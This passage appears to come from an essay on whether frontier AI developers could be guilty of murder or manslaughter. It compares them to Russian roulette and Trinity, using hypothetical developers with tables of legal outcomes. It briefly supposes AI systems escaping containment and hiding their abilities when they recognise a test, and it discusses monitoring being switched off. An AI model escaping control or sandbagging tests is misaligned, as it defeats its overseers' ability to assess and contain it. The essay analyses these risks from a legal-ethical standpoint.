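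The Trinity test was itself the dangerous act, because if the atmosphere could have burned, it would have made no difference that the explosion was an experiment in a desert. Testing a weak AI system on an isolated computer is more like firing a gun into sand, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that this comparison fails for a system that can break out. A developer who expects a system to be capable of breaking out needs working containment before testing it, and perhaps before finishing its training.

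Release exposes a system to far more people and situations than testing does, and Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing can cover them all. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after OpenAI released it in 2023. A system might also recognize a test and hide what it can do. A good test result is therefore some reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but not by much.

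GPT-4 also makes a better comparison with the ignition report than Trinity does. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for further research. OpenAI published this caveat as it released the model, so it is direct evidence of what the company knew at the time, though not of a 10 or 20 per cent risk.

Nora's conduct becomes reckless when she releases the system. Before that, building and testing it could be reasonable ways to check her 10 per cent estimate, as long as the containment was good and she was willing to stop. Victor's conduct becomes reckless earlier if he switches off the monitoring during testing, because the system might escape unnoticed. Edwin's serious failure comes between testing and release, when he has the results and time to read them but doesn't.

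### How the two readings change the grade

Under New York's old objective reading, only the danger mattered. In a revolver case on FindLaw, the judges thought it irrelevant whether the defendant knew that either of the first two chambers held a bullet. Under the subjective reading that replaced the objective one, the jury instruction from New York Courts requires a killer to be "as culpable as one whose conscious objective is to kill".

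The change matters most for Nora. On the objective reading, a jury could decide that a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone was grave enough for murder, and her year of delay would help her only if it had made the system safer. On the subjective reading, she would probably avoid a murder conviction because of the delay.

Victor could try the same defence, but he has nothing like Nora's delay, or even Maldonado's swerves, to support it. If the jury believed Edwin, it could not convict him of murder under either reading, because both require awareness of the risk.

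| Case | What decides the grade | Objective reading | Subjective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player who fires once at a stranger | Purpose | Murder | Murder, unless jurors think he cared about the stranger |
| Trinity physicists, for ignition only | Knowledge | No extreme indifference | No extreme indifference |
| Victor: 20%, cuts safeguards | Precautions | Murder | Probably murder |
| Nora: 10%, delays at real cost | Purpose, including her right to choose for others | Manslaughter, possibly murder | Manslaughter at most |
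| Edwin: one in 10,000, ignores evidence | Knowledge | Negligent homicide if sincere | Negligent homicide if sincere |

### Russian roulette and frontier AI side by side

Some differences between roulette and frontier AI favour developers, and others count against them. Some of the favourable ones help only developers who behave well. Victor can't claim credit for precautions he removed. The lack of consent makes AI worse than the usual game, in which the players agree to take part, but no worse than firing at a stranger.

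| Difference | Russian roulette | Frontier AI | Effect on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A thrill | Possible cures, longer lives and wealth, as well as profit | Lightens it if the benefits are real and need the risk |
| Precautions | None | Testing, monitoring and delays, of uncertain value | Lightens it if they are sincere and likely to work |
| Shared danger | The shooter is safe when he aims at someone else | Extinction would kill the developer too | Lightens it slightly, and only for the worst disasters |
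| Number of people | Usually one | Up to eight billion | Worsens it |
| Consent | Players usually agree, though a stranger does not | Hardly anyone at risk has agreed | Worsens it |
| Repetition | One pull in the standard example | A series of increasingly capable systems | Worsens it, unless developers learn enough between releases |
| Uncertain odds | Known exactly | Expert estimates from almost zero to 99 per cent | Cuts both ways: awareness of a grave risk is harder to prove, but uncertainty is a reason to wait |
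| Many participants | One person pulls the trigger | Rival companies, employees, investors and governments | Cuts both ways: one person's choice may matter less, but more people can be responsible |
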